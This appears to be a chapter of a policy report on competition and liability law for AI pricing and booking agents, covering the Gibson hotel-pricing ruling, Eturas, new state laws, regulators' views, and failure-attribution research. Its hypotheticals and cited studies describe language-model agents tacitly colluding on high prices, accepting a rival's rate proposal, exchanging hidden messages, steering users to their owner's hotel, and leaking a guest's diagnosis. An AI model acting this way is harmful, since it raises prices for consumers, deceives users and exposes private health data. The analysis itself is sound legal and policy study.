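The guests in *Gibson* claimed they had overpaid because several hotel companies on the Las Vegas Strip used GuestRev, a program from Cendyn. Each hotel continuously gave GuestRev its own prices and occupancy figures. The program recommended a rate for that hotel's rooms at least once a day, and the hotel could set it to "autopilot" so that the rates took effect automatically. A connected tool collected rivals' published prices. According to the complaint, Cendyn advertised that hotels accepted its recommendations 90 per cent of the time.

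The guests brought two claims. The first was that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its prices. The trial court dismissed this claim because the guests hadn't alleged enough facts to suggest such an agreement, and they later dropped their appeal of that dismissal. The second was that the separate contracts between Cendyn and each hotel had together raised prices.

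The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected the second claim in August 2025. Judge Bea wrote that hotels which agreed with each other to follow a third party's prices would "undoubtedly violate" Section 1, but that the guests hadn't shown how a hotel's own contract with Cendyn restrained competition. Each hotel remained free to charge a different price from the one Cendyn recommended, and the guests didn't allege that Cendyn pooled the hotels' confidential data or used one hotel's data to advise another. The hotels had also adopted the software at different times, from late 2004 for Caesars to around 2014 for others, which would be unusual for a cartel.

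US competition agencies had wanted a stricter rule. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2024) supported the guests' appeal. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), the agencies argued that competitors can break the law by sharing an algorithm that only suggests starting prices, even if their final prices differ. They also argued that firms can accept an invitation to act together by signing up with the same software company, without dealing with each other directly.

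The American Antitrust Institute asked for a larger group of judges to rehear the case (*AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, 2025). The Ninth Circuit refused in December 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case on 20 April 2026, as Law360 reports. The ruling therefore stands, but the Supreme Court's refusal doesn't endorse it, and appeal courts elsewhere in the country needn't follow it.

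At that stage of *Gibson*, the court assumed that the guests' factual allegations were true and asked whether they would amount to a violation, so its ruling doesn't establish that the hotels' rates were competitive. The appeal court also didn't decide whether the hotels had an understanding among themselves. Glad says that the guests lost mainly because they hadn't alleged such an understanding (a "rim"), and that a New Jersey court dismissed a similar case against casino hotels for the same reason.

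The ruling leaves economists with the uncomfortable possibility that a program can keep prices high without receiving anything confidential. GuestRev had access to its client's own results and rivals' published prices, which is much the same information that led GPT-4 agents to set high prices in Fish and colleagues' experiments.

### A message to every user of a booking system

In *Eturas* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice considered a different kind of hub, an online booking system through which Lithuanian travel agencies sold trips. The system's administrator sent the agencies a message about limiting discounts to 3 per cent and then changed the system so that larger discounts took extra steps. The agencies hadn't discussed this with each other.

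The court held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice, unless it publicly distanced itself, reported the matter or gave other evidence against the presumption. Sending the message didn't by itself prove that an agency had read it.

On the hotels' street, the booking service's agent might write to both pricing agents that "most partners are holding 130 this month". Both agents would read the message within seconds, and the owners might never see it. *Eturas* doesn't settle whether a hotel counts as knowing what its agent has read. If it does, hotels would need agents that recognise and object to such messages. Otherwise, an owner could protect herself by never looking at the logs.

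### New state laws

California's AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, adds a rule on "common pricing algorithms" to the state's antitrust law. The term covers any method that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price. Firms may not use or distribute such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and may not coerce another firm into adopting the price the algorithm recommends.

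AB 325 also makes it easier to start a case under the state's law. A complaint must plausibly allege an agreement, but it needn't rule out that the firms acted independently. This may help customers who can see matching prices but not the firms' contracts or messages.

The definition doesn't exclude public data, so a program like GuestRev could count as a common pricing algorithm merely because it reads rivals' posted rates. Using it wouldn't be illegal for that reason alone, since the plaintiffs would still have to show an agreement or coercion. Two hotels with separately developed agents would fall outside the definition. It is less clear whether the definition covers two hotels whose agents come from different firms but run on the same language model, because the shared model is arguably the "method".

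New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only housing but is stricter there. Landlords may not knowingly or recklessly set rents using recommendations from software that gathers data from several landlords and advises them all. Using such software can itself violate the law, so tenants have less need to show a separate understanding between landlords.

### When the hub is a language model

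Glad also discusses language models in his speech. He says he is not announcing a theory for criminal charges or making law, so his answers are a warning about how prosecutors think.

Glad starts with two competitors that use the same model, give it non-public data about prices or capacity, and follow its recommendations. If each understood that its data would shape the advice the other received, prosecutors may find an agreement. US law requires a meeting of minds, and Glad takes these to be the minds of the people who chose this arrangement.

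Glad suggests that training could turn a model into a hub, because most AI providers train on users' inputs by default. But a model learns from those inputs only when its developer trains it again, so this would be a slow way to share next week's occupancy figures. Many business contracts also exclude customers' data from training. A shared memory, or a tool that looks up every client's bookings, seems a likelier hub because it would share the figures immediately.

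Glad argues that intent depends on what people knew and what they did with that knowledge. An executive who uses an agent to coordinate with a rival's agent is as responsible as one who telephones the rival. Glad adds that blaming the model cannot replace a compliance programme. A lawyer's approval is no defence either, because prosecutors don't have to prove that the defendant knew the conduct was a crime.

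This covers the executive who wants a cartel but not the owner who only asked her agent to make a profit. She may become responsible if she reads that her agent has accepted a proposal to keep rates at 130 and lets the agent keep running. If the agent has only been matching published rates, she has learned of something she could lawfully do herself.

The CMA advises firms to make sure that a pricing tool isn't influenced by rivals' confidential information, even if they never receive that information directly. A firm may be breaking the law if it could reasonably expect a tool's recommendation to draw on such data. Suppliers that advise several rivals using each one's confidential figures can also be liable.

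That advice applies when the booking agent leaks to the Harbour's agent that the Station has only five rooms left. The Harbour didn't ask for the figure, but its agent will probably use it. After a few such messages, the Harbour's owner could hardly say that she didn't expect more. A filter on incoming messages would help her, though a privacy officer might think it unnecessary.

The CMA treats autonomous collusion as a possibility. It cites the experiments by Fish and colleagues and the work on hidden messages by Motwani and colleagues, and acknowledges that researchers have no overall consensus. It also cites Keppo and colleagues for the view that having more agents, and more varied ones, reduces the risk, although prices in those experiments mostly stayed above the competitive level. The CMA published a longer paper on consumers and AI agents in the same month. According to the law firm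 Pinsent Masons, that paper also warns that agents' behaviour could lead to collusive outcomes.

The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, is similarly cautious. Its *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), an opinion on the market for AI agents, reports that several companies raised the risk of algorithmic collusion. They thought it would arise only if agents began setting prices for sellers and negotiating them for buyers. The Autorité says this isn't certain to happen, and shopping agents that complete purchases weren't yet available in France when it wrote.

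None of these three documents reports a case in which a court or authority found that language-model agents had colluded.

### Steering and lock-in

Guests can also overpay because one company controls the agent that chooses for them. The Autorité gives much more attention to this risk than to collusion. By its count, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84 per cent of the world market for AI agents in May 2026. It says that less than 5 per cent of visits to French shopping sites now come directly from agents, but that this share could approach 25 per cent by 2030.

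If the company behind the traveller's assistant also owns the Station, the assistant could recommend it even when the Harbour is cheaper and closer to the clinic. Competition lawyers call this self-preferencing. It is harder to notice in an agent than on a search page, because the agent may present only one or two offers without explaining how it chose them. A hotel could also pay to appear first. Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets*, a law firm's summary of the CMA's concerns, mentions agents that steer users towards whatever benefits the company running them.

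Steering by one company alone isn't collusion. It can be an abuse of market power, but only if the company is dominant, meaning strong enough to act largely without regard to its competitors. A joint share of 84 per cent doesn't prove that any of the three developers is dominant. Hidden steering by a company that isn't dominant may still break consumer law.

A user can also find it hard to switch agents once she has given one access to her accounts, corrected its mistakes and taught it her preferences, because she may lose all of this by switching. The Autorité adds that agents that repeat purchases automatically may do so without checking whether a better or cheaper product has appeared.

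The hotel example shows how this could raise prices without collusion. Suppose 40 of every 100 guests have agents that rebook the same hotel without comparing rates, and each hotel has half of these captive guests. At 130 euros, the hotels still share a profit of 100. A hotel that undercuts slightly now takes 80 instead of 100, because its rival keeps the 20 from its own captive guests. But each hotel can also earn at least 20 by charging its captive guests 130, whatever the other does. Under ordinary competition, it earns about that much on average.

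Undercutting therefore gains 30 for one night and costs 30 on every later night, so lock-in doesn't change the condition for collusion in this example, which is still $\delta \ge 1/2$. With lock-in, however, competing hotels make a profit of about 40 a night from guests, compared with nothing when every guest shops around.

A company can also use an existing product to keep rival agents out. The Autorité describes several disputes:

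- Meta introduced terms that excluded rival assistants from WhatsApp. Italy's competition authority ordered it to suspend them in December 2025, and the European Commission imposed its own measures in June 2026. These are temporary orders, made before a final decision.
- Amazon blocked outside agents from its shop and obtained an injunction against the AI company Perplexity in March 2026. The injunction was on hold pending an appeal when the Autorité wrote in July. Amazon says that it is protecting customers' data and experience, and Perplexity says that it is protecting advertising revenue.
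- The owner of xAI accused Apple and OpenAI of making ChatGPT the only AI agent built into Apple's phones. The companies have since reconsidered that exclusivity.

The International Center for Law & Economics notes that bundling an agent with other products may improve quality and make transactions cheaper, and the Autorité recognises that users save time when they needn't switch between applications. The concern is that a dominant company might give its agent privileged access to data, or make customers take the agent to get an office program they need. It could also offer the agent almost free until competitors leave and then raise the price.

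The technical standards that let agents communicate also raise questions for competition law. In EU law, a standard that companies adopt together counts as an agreement between them. The Autorité thinks such agreements mostly help competition, because a small hotel can connect to every agent without negotiating separately with each developer. They become harmful if a dominant company controls the standard and sets unfair conditions for using it.

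| Practice | Collusion between rivals? | Abuse of market power? |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier advises both hotels on rates | If the hotels have an understanding, or exchange private data through the supplier | Possibly, if the supplier is dominant and imposes its terms |
| An assistant favours its owner's hotel | No | If the owner is dominant |
| A hotel pays an assistant to rank it first | No, because they aren't rivals | Possibly, if the assistant's owner is dominant |
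| An agent's developer makes it hard to switch | No | If the developer is dominant |
| Rivals adopt a common messaging standard | If they use it to restrict competition | If a dominant firm uses it to exclude others |

### Whether autonomous collusion needs a new rule

The case for keeping the present law is strong where people made the important decisions, such as joining a shared pricing service, giving it private data or leaving it running after learning how it worked. Glad expects software to leave more evidence than a traditional cartel, since logs record queries, inputs and changes of settings. More people may also know about the collusion, including the engineers who built the tool and the managers who sold it. The Justice Department paid its first antitrust whistleblower $1 million in January 2026 for information about rigged online car auctions, and the CMA offers informants up to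 £250,000.

These methods are weaker against separately developed agents that have learned to keep prices high. There may be no insider who knows about it, and the logs may contain only published rates and ordinary price changes. If the conduct is lawful, the expected penalty is zero even when an authority understands what happened.

The Autorité de la concurrence also prefers to start with existing law. It recommends enforcing that law fully, issuing non-binding guidelines if an innovation needs special treatment, and making any new legislation at EU level. Its press release, *AI agents*, says that the companies and other parties it consulted mostly favoured stable rules, because many laws already apply and new ones take a long time to write. Google and OpenAI were among the companies that gave evidence, and they may have their own reasons to prefer the present rules.

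UK regulators have taken a similar position. At an event described in the DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI*, a senior CMA official said that businesses remain responsible for what their AI agents say and do. The DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators, issued a joint statement on personal AI agents on 30 October 2026. The statement sets out how existing law applies to these agents and promises further cooperation between the regulators. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) now includes an outline of it.

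Harrington made the best argument for a new rule in 2019. He reasoned that US courts look for communication between firms because nobody can read a manager's mind to see why she keeps her price high, but that a program's strategy is easier to examine. He therefore proposed that the law prohibit pricing programs that reward rivals for high prices and punish them for low ones, even if nobody has communicated.

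This is harder with language models than with the programs Harrington had in mind, because no line of code contains the strategy. An authority could still test an agent by showing it a rival's price cut and recording its response. But a hotel's owner can't easily run this test before buying an agent, because the outcome also depends on which agent her neighbour uses, as it did in Lee's experiments. A fair rule would have to specify what she must do when she can't see which agent that is.

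A ban on punishment would also fail to cover the high prices that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues obtained without any threat. Hartline's swap-regret test could detect some of these prices, but it might also flag a hotel that merely prices badly. If the law banned high prices themselves, an authority would have to calculate the competitive rate for every location and season, which is close to setting prices.

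Lawyers have long objected to punishing tacit collusion because courts can't order a manager to ignore a competitor's posted price. Software weakens this objection because an authority can order a firm to remove an input, such as rivals' prices, from its pricing system. When Bichler and colleagues hid the rival's price from their agents, the markup roughly halved. The drawback of such an order is that an agent that can't see a rival's price also can't decide to undercut it. The RealPage settlement avoids most of this problem by restricting private data but not public prices.

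The UK has a power that falls between the two positions. The CMA can investigate a whole market and order changes without proving that firms reached any understanding, tacit or explicit. Such an investigation doesn't punish past conduct, so firms keep what they have already earned from high prices. But it would let the CMA examine the agents firms actually use and try a limited remedy before Parliament defines a new offence. That seems a better first step than a general ban while nobody has measured autonomous collusion by language models in a real market. US agencies can also study markets, but they generally have to show a violation of the law before they can order changes.

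## Who is responsible when several agents cause the harm

Finding the responsible firm is easy when one company uses one agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong advice its website's chatbot gave a passenger. On the hotels' street, however, four agents act for four deployers, and other companies supplied the agents' software.

Suppose the traveller's assistant asks the booking agent for a room near the clinic and mentions that the traveller is on dialysis. The booking agent saves the whole message. Later, the Station's agent finds the message in the booking service's memory and copies it into a confirmation under "guest needs". The confirmation goes to the traveller's employer, who is paying for the room and didn't know she was ill.

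### How responsibility gets diluted

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described the same difficulty in government, where so many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, a summary of a paper by UK regulators, uses the term for AI products in which one company provides the model, another builds a system around it and a third deploys the system.

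Each company on the street controls only part of the chain. The assistant's company can stop a message from going out, the booking service can delete the message from its memory, and the Station can control what its agent reads and what it prints on a confirmation. Each can truthfully say that its own step alone would not have told the employer anything.

Nobody foresaw the combination either. The Station's owner may have approved the "guest needs" field with late arrivals and cots in mind, before her agent could read old requests. Testing each agent alone wouldn't have revealed the problem. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes a study of more than 1,600 records of multi-agent runs. The study found that poor coordination and flawed system design did as much harm as the errors of individual models.

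After the leak, the records are split between firms. The assistant's log contains an outgoing message, and the Station's log contains a note that its agent read from memory. Connecting them also requires the booking service's log, and the traveller can't access any of the three.

Each company can then blame another. The Station blames the booking service for keeping the message, the booking service blames the assistant for sending it, and the assistant's company blames the model. The model's developer replies that it told customers in its terms to check what the model writes. These complaints are hard to settle because each is partly fair.

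Dividing responsibility among several companies also weakens each one's incentive to prevent leaks. Suppose leaks cause 1,000 euros of damage a year, and a filter that costs 300 euros would stop them. If four companies each expect to pay a quarter of the damage, the filter would save its buyer only 250 euros, so none of them buys it. A single company that had to pay for all the damage would buy the filter.

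### Cause, blame and payment

Hierarchical responsibility blames whoever is in charge, and collective responsibility blames the whole organisation. Thompson argues that both of these common answers distort the idea of responsibility. He prefers to judge each person by a causal criterion, which is roughly what they contributed, and a volitional criterion, which is roughly whether they did so knowingly and freely.

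Each criterion has its own kind of excuse. The Station's owner might offer the causal excuse that the employer would have found out anyway, or the volitional excuse that she didn't know her agent could read old requests. Thompson holds that an excuse may remove responsibility or only reduce it.

The usual test for a cause is whether the harm would have happened without it. In the leak, three things pass this test: the assistant's message, the booking service's memory and the Station's confirmation. The test works badly when agents duplicate each other's mistakes. If the traveller's loyalty profile had also contained her diagnosis, and the Station's agent had read both sources, removing either one alone would not have prevented the harm, so neither would count as a cause under the test.

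Blame depends on what people knew or should have found out. A company can cause a leak without deserving blame, for example if a supplier changed a setting overnight without telling anyone. Several people may each deserve blame for a different part of the harm, or nobody may deserve blame for the harm as a whole.

A third rule can compensate the victim without settling who was at fault. For example, the law often makes an employer pay for an accident that a delivery driver caused at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

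### The two harms, party by party

The table below gives the rough positions for the leaked diagnosis. It includes the company behind the assistant because that company had the best chance to stop the leak.

| Party | What it knew | What it controlled | What it could have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | That its models sometimes share too much, but nothing about this booking | The model's training | Some oversharing, but not this leak with any certainty |
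| Assistant's company | That the assistant held health details and wrote freely to other firms | What the assistant stored and sent | The whole leak, with a filter on outgoing messages |
| Booking service | That its memory kept entire requests | What the memory kept and who could read it | The spread to the Station |
| The Station | That its agent read the memory and wrote confirmations | Its agent's access and the form of the confirmation | The disclosure to the employer |
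| The Harbour | Nothing | Nothing relevant | Nothing |
| Traveller | That her assistant had her health details | Whether to give it those details | The leak, but only by giving up help with her treatment schedule |

For the raised price, suppose both owners told their agents only to maximise long-run profit. The agents read each other's published rates and occupancy figures in the booking service's memory, and settled on 130 euros instead of 100.

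| Party | What it knew | What it controlled | What it could have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | That language models had priced high in published experiments | How the model responds to an instruction to maximise profit | Perhaps some of the increase, though nobody has a reliable method |
| Booking service | Both hotels' rates and occupancy | Whether each hotel could see the other's bookings | The exchange of private figures, but not the matching of public rates |
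| The Harbour | Its own instructions and the Station's public rate | Its agent's instructions, inputs and final rate | Its own high rate, and probably the Station's, by cutting |
| The Station | Its own instructions and the Harbour's public rate | The same things for its own agent | The same, by cutting first |
| Traveller | The rates on offer, but not the competitive rate | Which room she booked | Nothing, except by staying elsewhere |

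The leak benefited nobody, and three companies could each have stopped it without giving up much. Either hotel could also have brought the price down alone, but it would have lost profit. That profit makes the high price easier to deal with than the leak in one respect, because a court could order the hotels to repay the extra 30 euros without deciding which of them started it, though only if they had broken a law.

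### Can software find the agent at fault?

Computer scientists study part of the causal question as failure attribution, the task of finding which agent and which step made a multi-agent system fail. A step is one action by one agent. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built the first test set for this task, Who&When, from 184 failures in 127 systems. The systems had been answering questions that required web searches, file handling and similar work. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), an algorithm assembled 126 of the teams, which contributed one failure each, and people designed the remaining team, which contributed the other 58.

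Zhang and colleagues call a step a decisive error if the task would have succeeded had somebody corrected that step and the later steps followed properly from the correction. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the failures, or nearly half an hour per failure. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their first labels and settled these by discussion.

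The researchers then had GPT-4o examine the logs in three ways: reading the whole log at once, judging one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half of the log that contained the error. Reading the whole log was best for identifying the agent responsible. It was correct 53.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 21 per cent for guessing. Judging one step at a time was best for identifying the decisive step, but was correct only 14.2 per cent of the time, barely above the roughly 12 per cent expected from guessing. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost no decisive steps.

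Later methods do considerably better. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) records a language model's internal activity as it reads each step of the log. A smaller program, trained on about 2,500 other runs, uses these records to rank the steps by how likely each is to be the decisive error. The table shows the share of decisive steps each method found on Who&When. The first two rows come from Zhang and colleagues and the rest from Jin and colleagues, who prepared the logs slightly differently.

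| Method | Algorithm-assembled teams | Human-designed team |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 19% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 15–26% | 7–9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, one step at a time | 32% | 19% |
| The method from *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* | 40% | 24% |
| ReCast | 45% | 33% |

Jin and colleagues also report that ReCast scored 91 per cent on a newer test, Who&When Pro, after training on another part of the same data. That score may be a poor guide to how it handles real failures. Each run in Who&When Pro contains a planted error, and Xu and Gao (2026) found in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that the planting left traces. In one of the test's systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error in all but one of 311 runs. Models trained on the labels for these errors scored almost 100 per cent, then lost between 31 and 99 points when the researchers added plausible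 reasoning to the later steps. Xu and Gao didn't test ReCast, so it is unknown how much it relies on such traces.

Incomplete records make it harder to identify which agent caused a failure and at which step. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failures with full records of what each agent received and wrote. With the full records, their method identified the right agent in 66 per cent of cases and the right step in 30 per cent. With only the agents' outputs, it did so in 54 and 17 per cent. Letting the method rerun the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy only to 33 per cent.

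An investigator on the hotels' street would be in a worse position than that, since she might have only one company's outputs. She also couldn't rerun the week with a different message unless all the companies cooperated.

Which agent is responsible also depends on how responsibility is defined. Suppose the booking service had a checking agent meant to remove health details, and it missed the mention of dialysis. Under the definition used by Zhang and colleagues, the assistant would be responsible, because correcting its message is the earliest fix that would have prevented the leak. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because they assign responsibility to the point where the last planned chance to recover was missed. Both definitions are reasonable for fixing software, but if they were used to decide who pays for the harm, different companies would have to pay.

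Experts disagree about which step caused a failure even when they use the same instructions. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently labelled 289 failures and differed on which step was at fault in up to about 60 per cent of cases. One expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another accepts that it started by writing code. The paper concludes that earlier tests made language models look worse than they are by marking defensible answers as wrong.

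That is encouraging for engineers, who can investigate several suspects, but it is a problem in a dispute over money, because each company could find an honest expert who blames a different step. Current methods can help an investigator decide where to look first, but they are wrong more than half the time, so their results aren't proof. They may be more useful for finding patterns. Across all the logs from the human-designed team, each of the three original methods correctly identified the agent that was most often at fault.

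None of these tests involved separate firms, a privacy leak or a high price. In all of them, everybody knows the task failed, but guests who pay 130 euros may never learn that anything went wrong.

### Duties under data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies in the EU and in a similar version in the UK, gives firms duties based on their role, without first determining which step was decisive in causing the harm. A controller decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf and must follow its instructions.

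On the street, the assistant's company is probably a controller. The booking service probably is too, because it decided to keep old requests for its own purposes. The Station is a controller for its guests' data. A model developer that only runs the model for these firms is probably a processor, but if it also trains new models on their messages, it becomes a controller for that use. The traveller does not have a controller's or processor's duties, because the law exempts purely personal activity.

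All of the controllers must limit personal data to what the task needs, and the law protects health data especially strictly. If several firms are responsible for damage from the same processing, the traveller can claim full compensation from any one of them, and that firm can then recover the others' shares. She therefore does not have to settle how much each firm owes, although the firms might still argue that storing the message and printing the confirmation were separate kinds of processing.

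In DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), the UK regulators warn that when agents blend data without human oversight, it may become harder to establish who the controller is. Consumers may then not know which organisation to complain to. (The paper is meant for discussion and isn't official policy.)

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, expects organisations to keep records, note the reasons for decisions and assess high risks in advance. For agents, the DRCF takes this to mean that firms should keep logs they can trace and explain to the people affected. Where a decision has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, a human must also be able to intervene meaningfully. That would cover refusing someone credit but probably not choosing a hotel room.

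These rules are still changing. According to Digital Watch, a UK reform that took effect in February 2026 replaced a near-ban on fully automated decisions with a more permissive system of safeguards. The ICO must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which will count as evidence in enforcement cases.

Data-protection law does little about the room price, because occupancy figures and nightly rates aren't personal data. Two hotels could exchange them regularly without breaching that law.

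### Liability for defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive also applies to companies that data-protection law may barely cover. The assistant's company would count as a manufacturer, and the model's developer could be liable for a defective component. The Station wouldn't be liable if it only used an agent that somebody else had made. Here too, if several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

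It also helps when records are split or software is complicated. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

However, the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. It doesn't cover overpaying by 30 euros or a loss of privacy by itself. If the assistant had booked a hotel in the wrong town and the traveller had ended up in hospital after missing a session, she might have a claim. For the two harms in the tables, she would have to rely on other laws.

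### Should the deployer always answer?

One objection is that responsibility isn't diluted, because whoever deploys an agent answers for it. According to Digital Watch's summary, UK regulators don't accept "my agent did it" as a defence. On this view, the Station shouldn't escape liability by blaming its agent, just as the airline couldn't by blaming its chatbot.

This rule works well when a customer deals with one company. It gives her somebody to sue, and it gives the company a reason to choose and supervise its agent carefully. With four deployers, it is less clear who is responsible for what. The traveller herself deployed the assistant, in the ordinary sense of the word, but it would be perverse to hold her responsible for the leak. The rule also doesn't help if no deployer has broken a law, which may be true of the high room price.

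The opposite worry is that the rule holds firms responsible for harm they could not have known about. Suppose the booking service opened its memory to hotels overnight without telling them. The Station's owner would be responsible for something that even a more careful owner could not have noticed. Making her pay would compensate the traveller, but it wouldn't lead her to do anything differently, and small hotels might stop using agents because they couldn't judge the risk.

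Deciding who pays separately from who is to blame answers most of this. The traveller is least able to investigate, so it seems fair that she can collect from any company with a real part in the leak. That company should then be able to recover the money from whoever had control, which in this version is mostly the booking service. Fines and other punishments should depend on what a firm knew or ought to have checked, so the Station's owner can't plead ignorance again once she learns what her agent can read.

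If the firms recover the cost of a leak from one another according to how much control each had over it, the company best placed to prevent the leak expects to pay most of that cost. This also restores its reason to buy the filter, which equal shares wouldn't do. But the firms can divide the cost by control only if they can reconstruct what happened.

### Identifiers, logs and contracts

Several firms and other groups that responded to the DRCF's consultation supported "Know Your Agent" checks, which would verify an agent's identity, purpose and permissions. A reliable identifier would show which firm's agent sent a message, so the traveller would know whom to contact, and it would make forged messages easier to spot. But it can't show whether the message was proper, and it is of little use unless it can be traced to a company that a customer can sue.

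Shared logs address the problem of split records, and the results from Chen and colleagues suggest they would help, but they would also create new risks. A log of the leak would contain another copy of the traveller's diagnosis, and a log that both hotels could read would show each hotel the other's bookings every night.

It might be safer for each company to keep its own log under a common transaction number and open it only to an investigator. The DRCF also mentions possible "transparency agents" that would monitor dealings between systems and keep an audit trail. Whoever ran such an agent would have to answer for its mistakes, which would add another party to the chain of responsibility.

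Contracts mainly address the problem of parties blaming one another. The booking service could promise not to store health details and to give notice before changing who can read its memory, and agree to cover the Station's losses if it breaks either promise. Some respondents wanted regulators to go further and require such governance along the whole supply chain. But contracts don't bind outsiders such as the traveller's employer, and a large booking service may push the risk onto small hotels. Two rival hotels also can't use a contract to agree on what their agents may charge, because that would be a cartel.

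None of these proposals does much to help firms foresee what their agents will do in combination. To do that, firms would have to test their agents together before connecting them, and repeat the tests whenever an agent changes. The UK's financial regulator already runs a supervised programme in which firms can try out AI agents. In a similar programme for booking services, testers could plant a made-up diagnosis in one agent's memory and check where it turned up.

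Human approval can catch some of what testing misses. The Station could require a person to approve any confirmation that contains a guest's personal needs, and any rate above 120 euros. Each approval would also create a record of what somebody at the hotel knew. However, industry respondents told the DRCF that monitoring every step is impractical, and the regulators note that people who receive too many requests start to approve them automatically. A receptionist who approves two hundred requests a day might well have approved the confirmation that mentioned dialysis.
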